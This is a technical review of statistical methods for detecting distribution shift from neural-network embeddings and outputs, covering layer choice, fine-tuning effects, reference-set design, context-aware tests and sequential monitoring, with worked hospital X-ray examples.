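A distance between input means doesn't detect a shift that leaves the mean unchanged, but a network can turn such a shift into a change in its mean activations. For example, the sets {−1, 1} and {−2, 2} both have a mean of 0. If a neuron replaces negative numbers with zero, its mean output is 0.5 on the first set and 1 on the second.

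Kirchler and colleagues proved that the power of their tests approaches 1 as the samples grow, if the training task is close enough to the comparison of interest and the model learns that task well enough. They acknowledge that the theorem gives no explicit guidance on choosing the training task.

In one experiment, a network trained to classify 118 dog breeds supplied embeddings for photographs of two similar breeds left out of its training, Irish wolfhounds and Scottish deerhounds. Tests on these embeddings beat the alternatives by a large margin. Embeddings from an autoencoder trained on the same photographs without labels did worse, though they still beat standard kernel tests. Across all the experiments, which also covered music, aircraft and facial expressions, the new tests cut the rate of missed differences by up to 35 percentage points compared with the closest competitor. With embeddings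 from an autoencoder trained on a different collection of brain scans, they also distinguished the scans of 314 people with Alzheimer's disease from those of 490 people without cognitive impairment, with a p-value of about 0.0001.

All of these comparisons concern the content of the recordings or images. None involves a new camera or scanner, so they don't show whether the last hidden layer is good for detecting changes in how the images were taken.

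*MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) tested changes of that kind. The method uses activation graphs, which record how much each neuron in one layer contributes to each neuron in the next, calculated as the first neuron's value multiplied by the weight of the connection. For each of ten classes, the researchers averaged the graphs of 1,000 training images. They described every new image by its ten distances from those averages and ran a KS test on each distance.

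This is closer to an ordinary embedding distance than it sounds. The squared distance between an image's graph and a class average works out as

Σ wᵢ² (hᵢ − h̄ᵢ)²

where hᵢ is the value of neuron i for the image, h̄ᵢ is its average for the class, and wᵢ² is the sum of the squared weights on its outgoing connections. For the network's final layer of weights, h is the embedding from the last hidden layer. MAGDiff therefore measures how far an embedding lies from each class's average, and gives more weight to neurons with more influence on the outputs.

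On handwritten digits, with 100 images in each sample and half of the candidate images altered, MAGDiff detected fairly strong noise in 93% of trials, compared with 18% for the classifier's outputs. It detected the strongest blur in 92% of trials, compared with 5% for the outputs. Averaged over all datasets, shifts and strengths, its power with 1,000 images was 80%, compared with 59% for the outputs. It did not improve on the outputs for label shift, as Arnal and colleagues had expected, because the outputs already summarise what the network has learned about the labels. They compared MAGDiff only with the outputs, so simple distances between embeddings might have done just as well.

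### How fine-tuning changes an encoder

Many deployed models start as a general pre-trained model, which developers then fine-tune, or train further, on a specific task. In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how fine-tuning affects the detection of unusual texts. They computed Mahalanobis distances from the embeddings of the language model RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning. The unusual texts either belonged to classes absent from the training data or belonged to familiar classes but came from a new source, such as film reviews from a different website. The table gives the average AUROC.

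| Embeddings | New classes | New source |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.742 | 0.933 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.885 | 0.723 |

Fine-tuning improved the detection of new classes because it taught the model to separate classes, but it made a new source harder to detect because it removed general features of the text, such as length, from the embeddings. Reviews in one film collection average 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) and those in another average 19, so length alone nearly separates the two collections. As fine-tuning for sentiment went on, a sentence's length became harder to predict from its embedding, and the AUROC fell too.

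*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) likewise reports near-perfect detection of texts from other domains using pre-trained language models without fine-tuning. The damage from fine-tuning may depend on the method, since *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (2023) found that parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes only a few parameters, did not make the pre-trained features worse. In Chen and colleagues' tests, at a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary texts, the fine-tuned model missed 81% of texts from a new source, while the original model missed 30%. A gentler method, which trains the output layer first and the rest of the model afterwards, reduced the fine-tuned model's miss rate to 60%.

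Fine-tuning can also make a shift easier to detect. In *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed tokens in Python functions without changing what the functions did. They then measured the cosine similarity between the original and altered functions' embeddings in the last layer of CodeBERT, a model pre-trained on program code. The average similarity fell from about 0.975 in the pre-trained model to 0.917 after fine-tuning to match code with written descriptions. That task relies on the words in the code, so fine-tuning probably made the embeddings more sensitive to them. In another example, where the programs came from a different period and the model stayed accurate, fine-tuning made little difference.

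### Middle layers

If the last layers specialise in the task, middle layers might keep more of the features that reveal other shifts. Arnal and colleagues found some support for this when they applied MAGDiff to different layers. On handwritten digits, its average power was 25% with the outputs, 52% at the last hidden layer and 56% two layers earlier. On pictures of clothing, the earlier layer reached 54%, while the last hidden layer (45%) did no better than the outputs (46%).

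Research on vision transformers, a common type of image model, is often only indirectly relevant. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the values in each layer and found that the final layers did worse, relative to the middle ones, the more the images differed from the pre-training data. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found the same pattern, except that the final layers were best after fine-tuning. Both studies measured how well each layer's values work for classifying shifted images, not for detecting the shift. A layer whose values hardly changed under a shift could work very well for classifying the images but would be little help in detecting the shift.

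Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, tested how well embeddings from each layer of CodeBERT separate unfamiliar code from familiar code. Their data were 8,065 pairs of C and C++ functions, each a function with a security flaw and its repaired version. They kept three kinds of unfamiliar code out of the training set: code from certain projects, flaws disclosed in 2024, and new patterns of repair. At each layer, they measured how far a function's embedding was from those of the nearest training functions and used that distance to tell the two groups apart.

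The best setting, with a mean AUROC of 0.739, used whitened embeddings from layer 3 of 12, without fine-tuning, and the distance to the single nearest neighbour. The table gives the AUROC for selected layers. Each figure is the best that any setting achieved, so the mean column is not the average of the other columns.

| Layer | Mean of the three shifts | New repair pattern | New project | Later date |
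|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.739 | 0.697 | 0.776 | 0.793 |
| 5 | 0.735 | 0.706 | 0.774 | 0.790 |
| 8 | 0.700 | 0.711 | 0.718 | 0.743 |
| 10 | 0.704 | 0.718 | 0.726 | 0.732 |
| 12 | 0.708 | 0.706 | 0.748 | 0.729 |

Ievtushenko and colleagues' results are weak evidence for their conclusion that fine-tuning makes the upper layers collapse onto the classification task. The last layer scored only 0.03 below the best one, and new repair patterns were easiest to detect at layer 10. The best fine-tuned model reached 0.735, almost the same as the model without fine-tuning. They also chose the best setting using the same test data they report, which tends to exaggerate its lead.

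Their AUROC at layer 0 had to be 0.500, because they used the vector of a special token that begins every input as the embedding, and before the first layer this vector is the same for every function. They interpret the score as a sign that tokens carry no information about the shift before the model has processed their context, but it would have been 0.500 whatever the other tokens contained.

How distance was measured mattered at least as much as the layer. Without whitening, the best AUROC was 0.710. With 100 neighbours instead of one, it was 0.598, probably because code can be familiar even if it resembles only one training example. A simplified Mahalanobis distance, which ignored correlations between dimensions, reached only 0.547.

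### Self-supervised encoders and foundation models

A self-supervised encoder learns from data without human labels. Roschewitz and colleagues used SimCLR, which makes two altered copies of each image, typically by cropping it and changing its colours. SimCLR then trains the encoder to give the two copies similar embeddings and to give different images different embeddings. The encoder therefore has to keep enough detail to tell images apart, whether or not that detail is relevant to a diagnosis.

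These encoders were the best at detecting subtle covariate shifts, and clearly better than encoders trained to classify images. With 1,000 chest X-rays, a SimCLR encoder detected every change in the proportion of women and in the mix of scanners, but only 65% of changes in prevalence. It was trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs, but sometimes outperformed a SimCLR encoder trained on the same type of medical image. A hospital could therefore download a suitable encoder instead of training one.

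An encoder trained to give altered copies of an image similar embeddings may miss shifts that resemble those alterations. If the copies differ in brightness, for example, a switch to a scanner that changes only the brightness may be hard to detect.

For text, a pre-trained language model can play the same role. Vargas and colleagues compared the 1.6 million tweets in Sentiment140 whose labels were inferred from emoticons with the 359 that people labelled by hand. They took the final embeddings from six language models and plotted the first two principal components. The two groups were visibly separate for five of the six models, most clearly for GPT-2, Falcon 7B and Llama-2 7B. RoBERTa and Falcon 1B showed some overlap.

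Vargas and colleagues call this plot an "ad hoc qualitative measure", since it has no p-value or false alarm rate. It can also miss a shift in any direction along which the embeddings normally vary little. Vargas and colleagues suggest that larger models separate the groups better, but acknowledge that the models also differ in training text and architecture, so size may not be the cause.

Some shifts are hard to detect with embeddings from a general-purpose encoder. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reports that small covariate shifts remained extremely difficult to detect with a range of anomaly detectors on vision transformer embeddings. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a general-purpose encoder detected images from other domains almost perfectly but was worse than a fine-tuned network at detecting new classes within a domain.

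### Combining sources to identify the type of shift

Classifier outputs detect prevalence shift better and self-supervised embeddings detect covariate shift better, so Roschewitz and colleagues combined them. They ran one KS test for each class probability and one MMD test on the embeddings, then applied a Bonferroni correction to all the p-values. A two-class classifier therefore needs three tests, each at a significance level of about 0.017. With 1,000 chest X-rays, the combined test detected close to 100% of shifts, averaged over changes in prevalence, sex and scanner. Embeddings alone detected 88% and outputs alone 60%.

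Arnal and colleagues gained little from combining outputs with MAGDiff, and attributed this to the stricter correction for multiple tests. But going from 10 tests to 20 raises the gap a KS test needs to reach significance by only about 6%. More likely, the outputs added little for detecting noise, blur and movement.

If the combined test reports a shift, Roschewitz and colleagues then try to identify its type:

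1. Estimate the prevalence in the candidate set from the classifier's outputs.
2. Resample the labelled reference set so that it has the same prevalence.
3. Compare the embeddings again. If they no longer differ significantly, report a prevalence shift.
4. If they still differ, a covariate shift is present, so compare the outputs again. If the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, report both types of shift. Otherwise, report a covariate shift alone.

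Like the partial check by Lipton and colleagues, this method adjusts the reference labels and looks for a remaining difference. With 500 images, or 250 examinations for mammograms, it correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts and 87% of covariate shifts on average. It correctly identified 75% of combined shifts in sex and prevalence.

The method has two weaknesses. It treats the lack of a significant difference as evidence of no difference, so with a small candidate set it may miss a new scanner and report only a prevalence shift. It can also misclassify a covariate shift as a prevalence shift. For example, a new scanner that makes healthy lungs look hazy will raise the estimated prevalence. Resampling the reference set to match that estimate may then make the outputs agree, in which case the method will report a change in prevalence that never happened.

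Even a correct answer is fairly broad. Roschewitz and colleagues note that their method can't distinguish a change in patients from a change in scanner, and they suggest adding statistics from the images' records.

### Why no signal works for every task

Shi and colleagues ran the widest comparison of this kind for program code, with five models, seven tasks and five types of shift. They scored individual programs mainly from the model's predictions, such as its confidence, or from the distance between a program's embedding and those of familiar programs. The table gives the best AUROC from each approach for some of the shifts, averaged over models and datasets.

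| Task | Shift | Predictions | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying code | Tokens | 0.571 | 0.663 |
| Classifying code | Syntax | 0.557 | 0.585 |
| Classifying code | Time | 0.518 | 0.574 |
| Finding code that matches a description | Tokens | 0.873 | 0.584 |
| Finding code that matches a description | Syntax | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| Generating code | Programming language | 0.993 | 0.684 |
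| Generating code | Time | 0.532 | 0.676 |

For classification, distances did slightly better than predictions throughout. For search, the score of the best match was the best signal of a change in tokens. Changing the tokens in a function removes words it shared with its description, which directly lowers this score.

The score of 0.993 for a new programming language relies on the probability that the model gives to the correct output, but a monitoring system would not have the correct output. The model's uncertainty about each token scored 0.847, which is still better than the embedding distance.

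No model was consistently best. With Mahalanobis distances for classification, RoBERTa had the lowest average AUROC (0.570) and CodeT5 the highest (0.619). With matching scores for search, RoBERTa was slightly ahead of the other four models. Good performance on one task is therefore not a reliable basis for choosing a model for another.

Many of these AUROCs are close to 0.5, but they measure how well the scores separate individual programs. If the scores in each group are normally distributed with equal spread, a test comparing the average scores of 200 programs from each group would detect a shift with an AUROC of 0.585 about 86% of the time.

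### Choosing a source for each aim

The best single choice for detecting as many kinds of change as possible is a separate encoder not fine-tuned for the deployed task, preferably a self-supervised one. It should not be the only source, because the one in the chest X-ray experiment missed about a third of changes in prevalence. Adding the deployed model's outputs catches those changes with little extra work, and checks on the raw data can find noise and formatting faults that don't show up in the embeddings.

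To detect changes that affect the deployed classifier, the hospital should start with that classifier's outputs. A separate encoder is a poor substitute because it may raise an alarm about a change that doesn't affect the classifier, or miss tiny changes that an attacker designed to fool that specific classifier.

The classifier's last hidden layer can provide a warning before the outputs change much, but some of its alarms will come from changes along directions that don't affect the final layer's output, as in the altered embeddings of Badea and colleagues. Middle layers are worth trying when the last hidden layer misses changes in style or image quality, though the evidence doesn't favour any particular depth.

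The hospital can choose the layer, the whitening and the distance by testing them on changes in its own archive, such as the month when it replaced a scanner. It should fix these choices before it looks at a new candidate set. If it tries 12 layers on the new images and reports the smallest p-value without correcting for multiple tests, the false alarm rate will exceed the nominal 5%, and could reach 46% if the layers' results were independent.

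## Choosing the reference set and the candidate set

The third premise in the case for embedding distances is that one can calibrate the distance by finding how large it would be without a shift. A raw distance has no fixed scale. In one set of experiments on handwritten digits, one measure gave about 2.8 for two samples from the same training set, while another gave about 1.4 for two sets with no digits in common.

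A permutation test calibrates the distance between two samples by assuming their images are interchangeable, but a hospital's images often aren't. Patients who arrive at night differ from those who arrive by day, and an encoder may embed its training images differently from new ones. The choice of images for the reference and candidate sets therefore affects how strongly an alarm indicates a shift.

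### Two ways to set a threshold

Those digit experiments come from Betthauser, Chajewska and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Distribution Shifts using Latent Space Representations*, who proposed two tests. Their perturbation test adds noise to the reference embeddings until they stop being useful:

1. Add a little random noise to every reference embedding.
2. For each embedding, find its nearest neighbours in the original set and in the noisy copy. The average fraction of neighbours that stay the same is the nearest-neighbour recall.
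3. Increase the noise until the recall falls below a chosen level, such as 80%.
4. Return to the strongest noise that passed, make several copies with that much noise, and take their median distance from the original set as the threshold.
5. Report a shift if the candidate set is further than the threshold from the reference set.

Recall is a natural criterion for a search engine because the engine returns nearest neighbours, but users can choose another performance measure. The threshold specifies how much change is tolerated, so it has no associated false alarm rate.

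Their subsample test estimates how much the reference set varies internally:

1. Draw two subsamples from the reference set and measure the distance between them. Repeat this to get a list of reference-to-reference distances.
2. Draw one subsample from the reference set and one from the candidate set, and measure the distance between them. Repeat this to get a list of reference-to-candidate distances.
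3. Use a t-test, which compares two averages, to check whether the lists differ. Report a shift if the p-value is below 0.05.

Betthauser and colleagues used 15 subsamples of 1,000 embeddings per run, and ran the procedure 20 times for each pair of datasets.

### Local energy and persistence diagrams

Besides the energy distance, Betthauser and colleagues used two less common measures. The local energy distance has the same form as the energy distance, but it compares each embedding only with its k nearest neighbours:

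mean ‖a − b‖ (b near a) + mean ‖b − a‖ (a near b) − mean ‖a − a′‖ − mean ‖b − b′‖

The paper sets k to 5. Its formula restricts only the first two averages to neighbours, but this would give negative results for similar sets, and the reported results are positive. The restriction presumably applies to all four averages, with each embedding counting as its own nearest neighbour in its own set. That would also explain why two samples from the same distribution are about 2.8 apart instead of close to 0. The local energy distance is sensitive to fine structure that the ordinary energy distance tends to miss, but the local version can miss a change in the overall width of the data.

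The other measure compares the shapes of the two sets. It places a ball around each embedding and grows all the balls at the same rate. Each embedding starts as its own cluster, and clusters merge when their balls touch. Loops and hollow spaces also form and then fill in as the balls grow. A persistence diagram records the radii at which each cluster, loop and hollow space appears and disappears. For example, if the embeddings are 0, 1 and 5, the clusters at 0 and 1 merge at a radius of 0.5, and the cluster at 5 joins them at a radius of 2. To compare two diagrams, Betthauser and colleagues used the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the points of both diagrams onto many lines and averages the one-dimensional Wasserstein distances.

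This measure would miss a shift in which a new scanner moved every embedding by the same vector, although they describe it as flexible enough for all types of shift. The balls would meet at the same radii, so the two diagrams would be identical and the distance would be 0. The measure is also slow. On handwritten digits, one run took about 29 seconds, compared with 5 for the energy distance and 1 for the local energy distance.

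### Results on handwritten digits

Betthauser and colleagues compared the MNIST training images with themselves, with the ordinary MNIST test images, and with two altered test sets. To change the proportions of the digits, they split them into two groups, then removed 90% of the images in one group from the training set and 90% of those in the other from the test set. In the most extreme comparison, the two sets had no digits in common. The table shows how many of the subsample test's 20 runs reported a shift, and the single result of the perturbation test.

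| Comparison | Local energy | Energy | Persistence diagrams | Perturbation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images with themselves | 0 | 1 | 1 | No shift |
| Ordinary training and test sets | 20 | 4 | 20 | Shift |
| Different proportions of digits | 20 | 20 | 20 | Shift |
| No digits in common | 20 | 20 | 20 | Shift |

All the tests detected the large changes, but they disagreed about the ordinary train-test split. The local energy distance was usually 2.80 to 2.84 between two training subsamples and 2.98 to 3.02 between a training and a test subsample, while the energy distance was about 0.03 in both cases. All 20 runs used the same two datasets, so "20 of 20" means only that the result is repeatable for this split.

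The distances are hard to compare between rows because each altered training set had its own classifier, and therefore its own encoder. The energy distance was about 2.0 when only the proportions differed and about 1.4 when the sets had no digits in common. The local energy distance was lower in the first case, at about 5.1, than in the second, at about 7.3.

Comparing the training images with themselves is a weak check on false alarms. In the perturbation test, this distance was exactly 0, so the test could not have reported a shift. A hospital needs to know how the test behaves on new images from the same source, and noisy copies are a poor substitute for new images. Suppose the reference embeddings are 1 and 4, and k is 1. A noisy copy might be 1.1 and 3.9, at a local energy distance of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 from the reference. A fresh sample from the same distribution might be 2 and 5, at a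 distance of 1 + 1 = 2. Each embedding in the noisy copy stays close to its original, but a fresh sample has no such pairs. A threshold based on noisy copies can therefore be far too low. On the ordinary MNIST split, the threshold was 0.60 and the measured distance was 2.43, but it is unclear how much of the difference came from a shift.

### Why overlapping subsamples cause false alarms

The subsample test has a related problem, because two subsamples of the same reference set can share images. Let G be the average distance between two different images from one distribution, N the number of reference images, and m the size of each subsample. The average distance within a subsample, including each image's distance of 0 to itself, is G(1 − 1/m). If there is no shift, the energy distance between a reference subsample and a candidate subsample is on average

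2G − 2G(1 − 1/m) = 2G/m

For two subsamples of the same reference set, a fraction 1/N of the pairs match an image with itself. The average energy distance is then

2G(1 − 1/N) − 2G(1 − 1/m) = (2G/m)(1 − m/N)

Even without a shift, reference-to-reference distances are smaller than reference-to-candidate distances by a fraction m/N. With subsamples of m = 1,000 from N = 10,000 images, the gap is 10%. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) calls a closely related problem "window-sharing bias". It arises when the images that stand in for new data also belong to the reference set, which makes the distances expected without a shift look too small.

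Repeated subsampling also makes the t-test's p-values too small, because the test treats the distances as independent although they all come from the same images. Drawing 1,000 subsamples instead of 15 adds no new images, but it lowers the p-value whenever the two lists have different averages. With enough subsamples, the test will indicate a shift between almost any two finite sets, including two random halves of the same collection.

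If m = N, each subsample is the whole reference set, so the reference-to-reference distance is always 0. The test will then report a shift for practically any candidate set, because any distance above 0 counts as unusual. This seems to have happened with PovertyMap, a collection of satellite images for estimating wealth. When Betthauser and colleagues used its in-domain test set as the reference, all three measures gave reference-to-reference distances of 0.00, probably because that set has no more than 1,000 images. The shift in PovertyMap was probably real, since comparisons with the much larger training set also found one.

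When they instead compared PovertyMap's 9,797 training images with the in-domain test set, the subsample test reported a shift in 11 of 20 runs with the local energy distance, 4 with the energy distance and 18 with persistence diagrams. The dataset's creators designed these two sets to come from the same domain. The overlap alone would make the average reference-to-reference energy distance about 10% too small, so it's hard to tell which of these alarms were justified.

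Using subsamples that share no images removes the bias. An ordinary permutation test on the two full sets is simpler and also gives a valid p-value if the images are interchangeable.

### Why training images make a poor reference set

If the reference set contains images that the encoder was trained on, even a correct two-sample test can report a shift when the source has not changed. This happens because training pulls the embeddings of those images towards the rest of their class, while the embeddings of new images from the same source tend to lie further out.

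The MNIST classifier of Betthauser and colleagues was right on 99.4% of its training images and 98.4% of the test images, or about 60 and 160 errors per 10,000 images. Any trained classifier normally shows some gap like this. The local energy distance responds to the fine structure of clusters, so it would be especially likely to detect the looser clusters that accompany the gap.

The usual solution is to set some images aside before training and use them as the reference set, as Rabanser and colleagues did in *Failing Loudly*. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, likewise assume that the user has a sample for the detector that is separate from the classifier's training data. Setting images aside isn't necessary if the encoder never learned from the hospital's images.

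Rabanser and colleagues found a shift between the training and test sets in the ordinary MNIST split, even with held-out images. To find the cause, they trained a classifier to distinguish the two sets and looked at the images it assigned most confidently to the test set. Many were sixes. On average, the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, while those in the test set were more open and better centred.

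They then ran KS tests on the pixels of the sixes alone. The smallest p-value was 0.00000000027, far below the Bonferroni threshold of about 0.00006 for 784 pixels. They had chosen the sixes after looking at the data, which makes a small p-value more likely. But the result would still be highly significant after correcting for all ten digits, which lowers the threshold to 0.05/7,840, or about 0.000006. The test used only pixels, so an encoder's fit to its training images can't explain the result.

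The ordinary MNIST split therefore contains a real but slight shift, which Rabanser and colleagues judged harmless to their classifier. Some of the 20 alarms from the local energy distance may come from this shift, and others from the encoder's fit to its training images. One could separate these causes by holding out some MNIST training images and comparing them with both the rest of the training set and the test set.

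### When the candidate set covers only part of the reference set

A candidate set can differ from the reference set without containing anything new. Suppose each embedding is a single number, 0 for daytime X-rays and 4 for night-time X-rays. The reference set is half daytime and half night-time, and the candidate set comes from one night. The average distance is 2 between the sets, 2 within the reference set, and 0 within the candidate set. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 2 − 2 − 0 = 2, even though the classifier has handled images just like these before.

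A hospital that tested each night's images against a full year of images would get an alarm almost every night. A candidate set from a single ward, scanner or diagnosis would cause the same problem. Making the test less sensitive would reduce these alarms, but it would also miss real changes. If the only difference is the time of day, the hospital can compare night-time images with earlier night-time images. Matching the sets this way is harder when several conditions vary at once, or when a condition is continuous, such as a patient's age.

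*Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) presents a more general solution. The user chooses a context, a set of conditions that may change without causing an alarm. The test then checks whether images with the same context have the same distribution in both sets. It should ignore any difference that a change of context explains, detect any other, and give priority to contexts that are common in the candidate set.

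The method borrows from causal inference. Membership of the candidate set plays the role of a medical treatment, and the test estimates the effect of this "treatment" on images with the same context:

1. Set aside some of the contexts in the candidate set, for example a quarter.
2. For each of these contexts, compute an MMD that gives most of the weight to images with similar contexts. The test statistic is the average of these MMDs.
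3. Train a model to estimate e(c), the probability that an image with context c belongs to the candidate set.
4. Reassign each image to the candidate set with probability e(c), or to the reference set otherwise, and recompute the statistic. Repeat this many times to get a p-value.

Suppose the reference set has 500 daytime and 500 night-time images, and the candidate set has 100 night-time images. An ordinary permutation test would put daytime images in the shuffled candidate sets, so the real candidate set would look unusual. The probability e(c) that an image with context c belongs to the candidate set is 0 for daytime images and 100/600, or 1/6, for night-time images. If the test assigns images to the candidate set with these probabilities, the shuffled candidate sets contain only night-time images, like the real one.

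In a simulation, Cobb and Van Looveren drew each context from a normal distribution with variance 1 and added independent noise, also with variance 1, to get each observation, so the reference observations had variance 2. If the variance of the candidate contexts falls to 0.25, the variance of the observations falls to 1.25, even though the relation between context and observation is the same. Ordinary two-sample tests gave far too many false alarms after even a slight narrowing of the contexts, but the context-aware test kept false alarms at the intended rate.

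They also compared their test with an ordinary MMD test on a subset of the reference data chosen to match the candidate set's contexts. This simpler method worked fairly well for a single numerical context, but gave too many false alarms when the context was a classifier's six class probabilities for ImageNet photographs. The context-aware test kept the right false alarm rate in both cases. When only one or two of the six classes had changed, it was also more powerful than an ordinary MMD test on all the data.

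The choice of context determines which changes the test will ignore. If the context is the classifier's predictions, a rise in pneumonia would not cause an alarm as long as the new pneumonia images looked like the old ones. That is useful for detecting a new scanner but bad for monitoring prevalence. The reference set must also include every context that occurs in the candidate set. If the hospital has no earlier images from children, no choice of weights can show whether its new images of children are typical.

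### Allowing a range of mixtures

Another way to tolerate changes in composition is to calibrate the threshold for a range of mixtures. Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Test*, did this for physical systems such as power grids, where the aim was to detect conditions that make the system unstable too often. They started with labelled examples, separate from those used to train the encoder, and divided the embeddings into a stable group R₀ and an unstable group R₁. If the user accepts instability in up to a fraction α of cases, the acceptable mixtures are

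(1 − λ)R₀ + λR₁, for λ between 0 and α

For several values of λ, they drew many batches of the same size as the candidate set and measured each batch's distance from a mixture with λ = α/2. For each λ they found the distance that only 10% of batches exceeded, and they used the largest of these distances as the threshold.

In two simulated mechanical systems, an ordinary two-sample test on the raw inputs raised an alarm for every harmless shift. The calibrated test did so for 14% of harmless shifts in one system and 13% in the other, close to the intended 10%. On a power-grid benchmark, the calibrated test had a false alarm rate of 10% and missed 1% of the unacceptable mixtures. The test on raw inputs had a false alarm rate of only 1% but missed 18% of the unacceptable mixtures.

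A hospital could use the same method to allow pneumonia rates between, say, 5% and 15%. The guarantee assumes that the embeddings within each group keep the same distribution, which is similar to the label shift assumption. A new scanner could change those embeddings and cause an alarm even if the pneumonia rate stayed within the allowed range.

### How large the sets should be

A larger candidate set gives the test more power but takes longer to collect. At a hospital that does 100 X-rays a day, collecting 64 images takes less than a day, while collecting 1,000 takes ten days.

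*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* measured the benefit of larger sets for aerial photographs. Almansour and Tonguz trained classifiers on one collection of scenes, then tested windows of 16, 32 or 64 consecutive photographs from two other collections. They kept only the scene types that the collections shared, so the new windows contained no unfamiliar classes. The detection rate, which is the proportion of shifted windows that caused an alarm, generally rose with window size, but the size of the improvement depended on the test. For one classifier and one of the new collections, the Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up squared gaps between two cumulative distributions, had a high detection rate even with 16 photographs. A test based on the Hellinger distance, which compares two histograms, had a low rate with small windows. A test that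 raises too many alarms in general can also have a high detection rate, so a high rate with 16 photographs is useful only if the same test rarely raises alarms on unshifted windows of that size.

With a sliding window, each new image replaces the oldest one, so the monitor can test after every image instead of waiting for a completely new window. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, used sliding windows to monitor models that screen a language model's prompts for harmful content. The monitor ran a KS test on each model's scores. It detected a shift after an average of 40 prompts with a window of 100 and 46 with a window of 200. The smaller window was faster because new prompts made up a larger share of it sooner, but it had slightly more false alarms.

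The size of the reference set matters too. In one of Leong's experiments, harmful prompts gradually rose to 30% of each stream. The KS monitor detected the change in 4 of 10 streams with 100 reference scores and in all 10 with 500, because the reference distribution was less noisy and the threshold could be lower. The experiment covered only one classifier and one type of shift, but a larger reference set should generally help when the candidate window stays the same size.

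A large reference set makes each test slower, since kernel tests compare every new image with every reference image. Bar-Shalom and colleagues avoid this slowdown by using the reference set only once. They choose several confidence levels and calculate bounds on the fraction of inputs for which the classifier's confidence should exceed each level. For a new window, the detector only computes these fractions and checks them against the bounds. They report that this cuts computing time by a factor of about 100,000. However, because the method uses only the classifier's confidence, it will miss shifts that change the embeddings but leave the confidence the same.

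### Frozen and moving references

A frozen reference set stays the same for as long as the model is in use. A moving reference set consists of recent data, such as the previous month's images, and can miss slow changes. Suppose the mean of one embedding coordinate moves by 0.05 standard deviations a month. With 1,000 images from each month, a test comparing two consecutive months has only about a 20% chance of detecting the change. After a year the total change is 0.6 standard deviations, which a test against the original images would almost certainly detect.

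However, a frozen reference becomes less useful after a permanent harmless change. If the hospital replaces a scanner and confirms that the classifier still works, a test against the old images will keep detecting the same change, which may hide a new one. Leong froze the reference during the experiments but recommends a moving one for long deployments with gradual harmless changes, without having compared the two directly.

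A hospital can compare its current images with both a frozen reference set and the previous month's images. The frozen set should contain images on which someone has checked the classifier's accuracy, because only a comparison with those images is relevant to whether the old test score still holds. The hospital should add images from a new scanner to this set only after checking the classifier on labelled examples of them. The comparison with the previous month can help date a sudden change.

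### Repeated testing

A test with a 5% false alarm rate is unsuitable for constant monitoring without a correction. If a hospital tests 100 independent windows and nothing has changed, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

A Bonferroni correction would lower the significance level of each test to 0.05/100, or 0.0005. A permutation test would then need at least 1,999 shuffles, because 999 shuffles can't produce a p-value that low. The correction also requires the hospital to decide in advance how many tests it will run.

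For a monitor with no end date, it is more natural to choose the average time between false alarms. A monitor that tests after every image, with a false alarm probability of 1/5,000 each time, gives on average one false alarm per 5,000 images. The probability of at least one false alarm within the first 5,000 images is still 63%. Researchers weigh this average against the delay in detecting a real change. *Optimal Online Change Detection via Random Fourier Features* (2025), for example, compares a fast approximation of the MMD with earlier methods on these two quantities.

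With sliding windows, it's hard to find the right threshold because consecutive tests use almost the same data. A window of 100 images shares 99 with the next window, so if the first doesn't cause an alarm, the second probably won't either. A threshold set for a single test will therefore give fewer false alarms than intended, and will also delay the detection of real shifts. Cobb and colleagues solved this with simulated streams, using windows of W images:

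1. Choose 2W − 1 reference images at random to serve as a simulated stream, and use the rest as the reference set.
2. Move a window along the stream, and record its distance from the reference set at each of the W positions.
3. Repeat this for many random choices of stream. Set the first threshold so that the desired fraction of streams exceed it at the first position.
4. Discard those streams, and use the remaining ones to set the threshold for the second position. Continue in this way for all W positions.
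5. During monitoring, use these thresholds in order, then keep using the last one.

Discarding streams that have already caused an alarm accounts for the dependence between consecutive tests. The simulated stream and the reference set never share images, so there is no window-sharing bias.

Cobb and colleagues tried this on tissue scans from several hospitals, using a 32-dimensional embedding of each scan and windows of 100 scans. They aimed for one false alarm per 5,000 scans and got one per 4,949 on average. After scans started to come from a new hospital, the monitor took 53 scans on average to raise an alarm, by which point about half of the window was new. In tests on artificial data, the average time between false alarms was within about 1% of the target, while two earlier methods were off by around 20%.

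Other sequential tests limit the probability of ever giving a false alarm. One type works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. It starts with a wealth of 1 and updates it after each new score s:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(s − μ))

Here μ is the average reference score and λ is the size of the bet, fixed before s is used and small enough that the wealth can't become negative. If the average score is still μ, the expected wealth doesn't grow, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This is therefore the maximum probability of a false alarm if the alarm is set at 20, however long the monitoring lasts.

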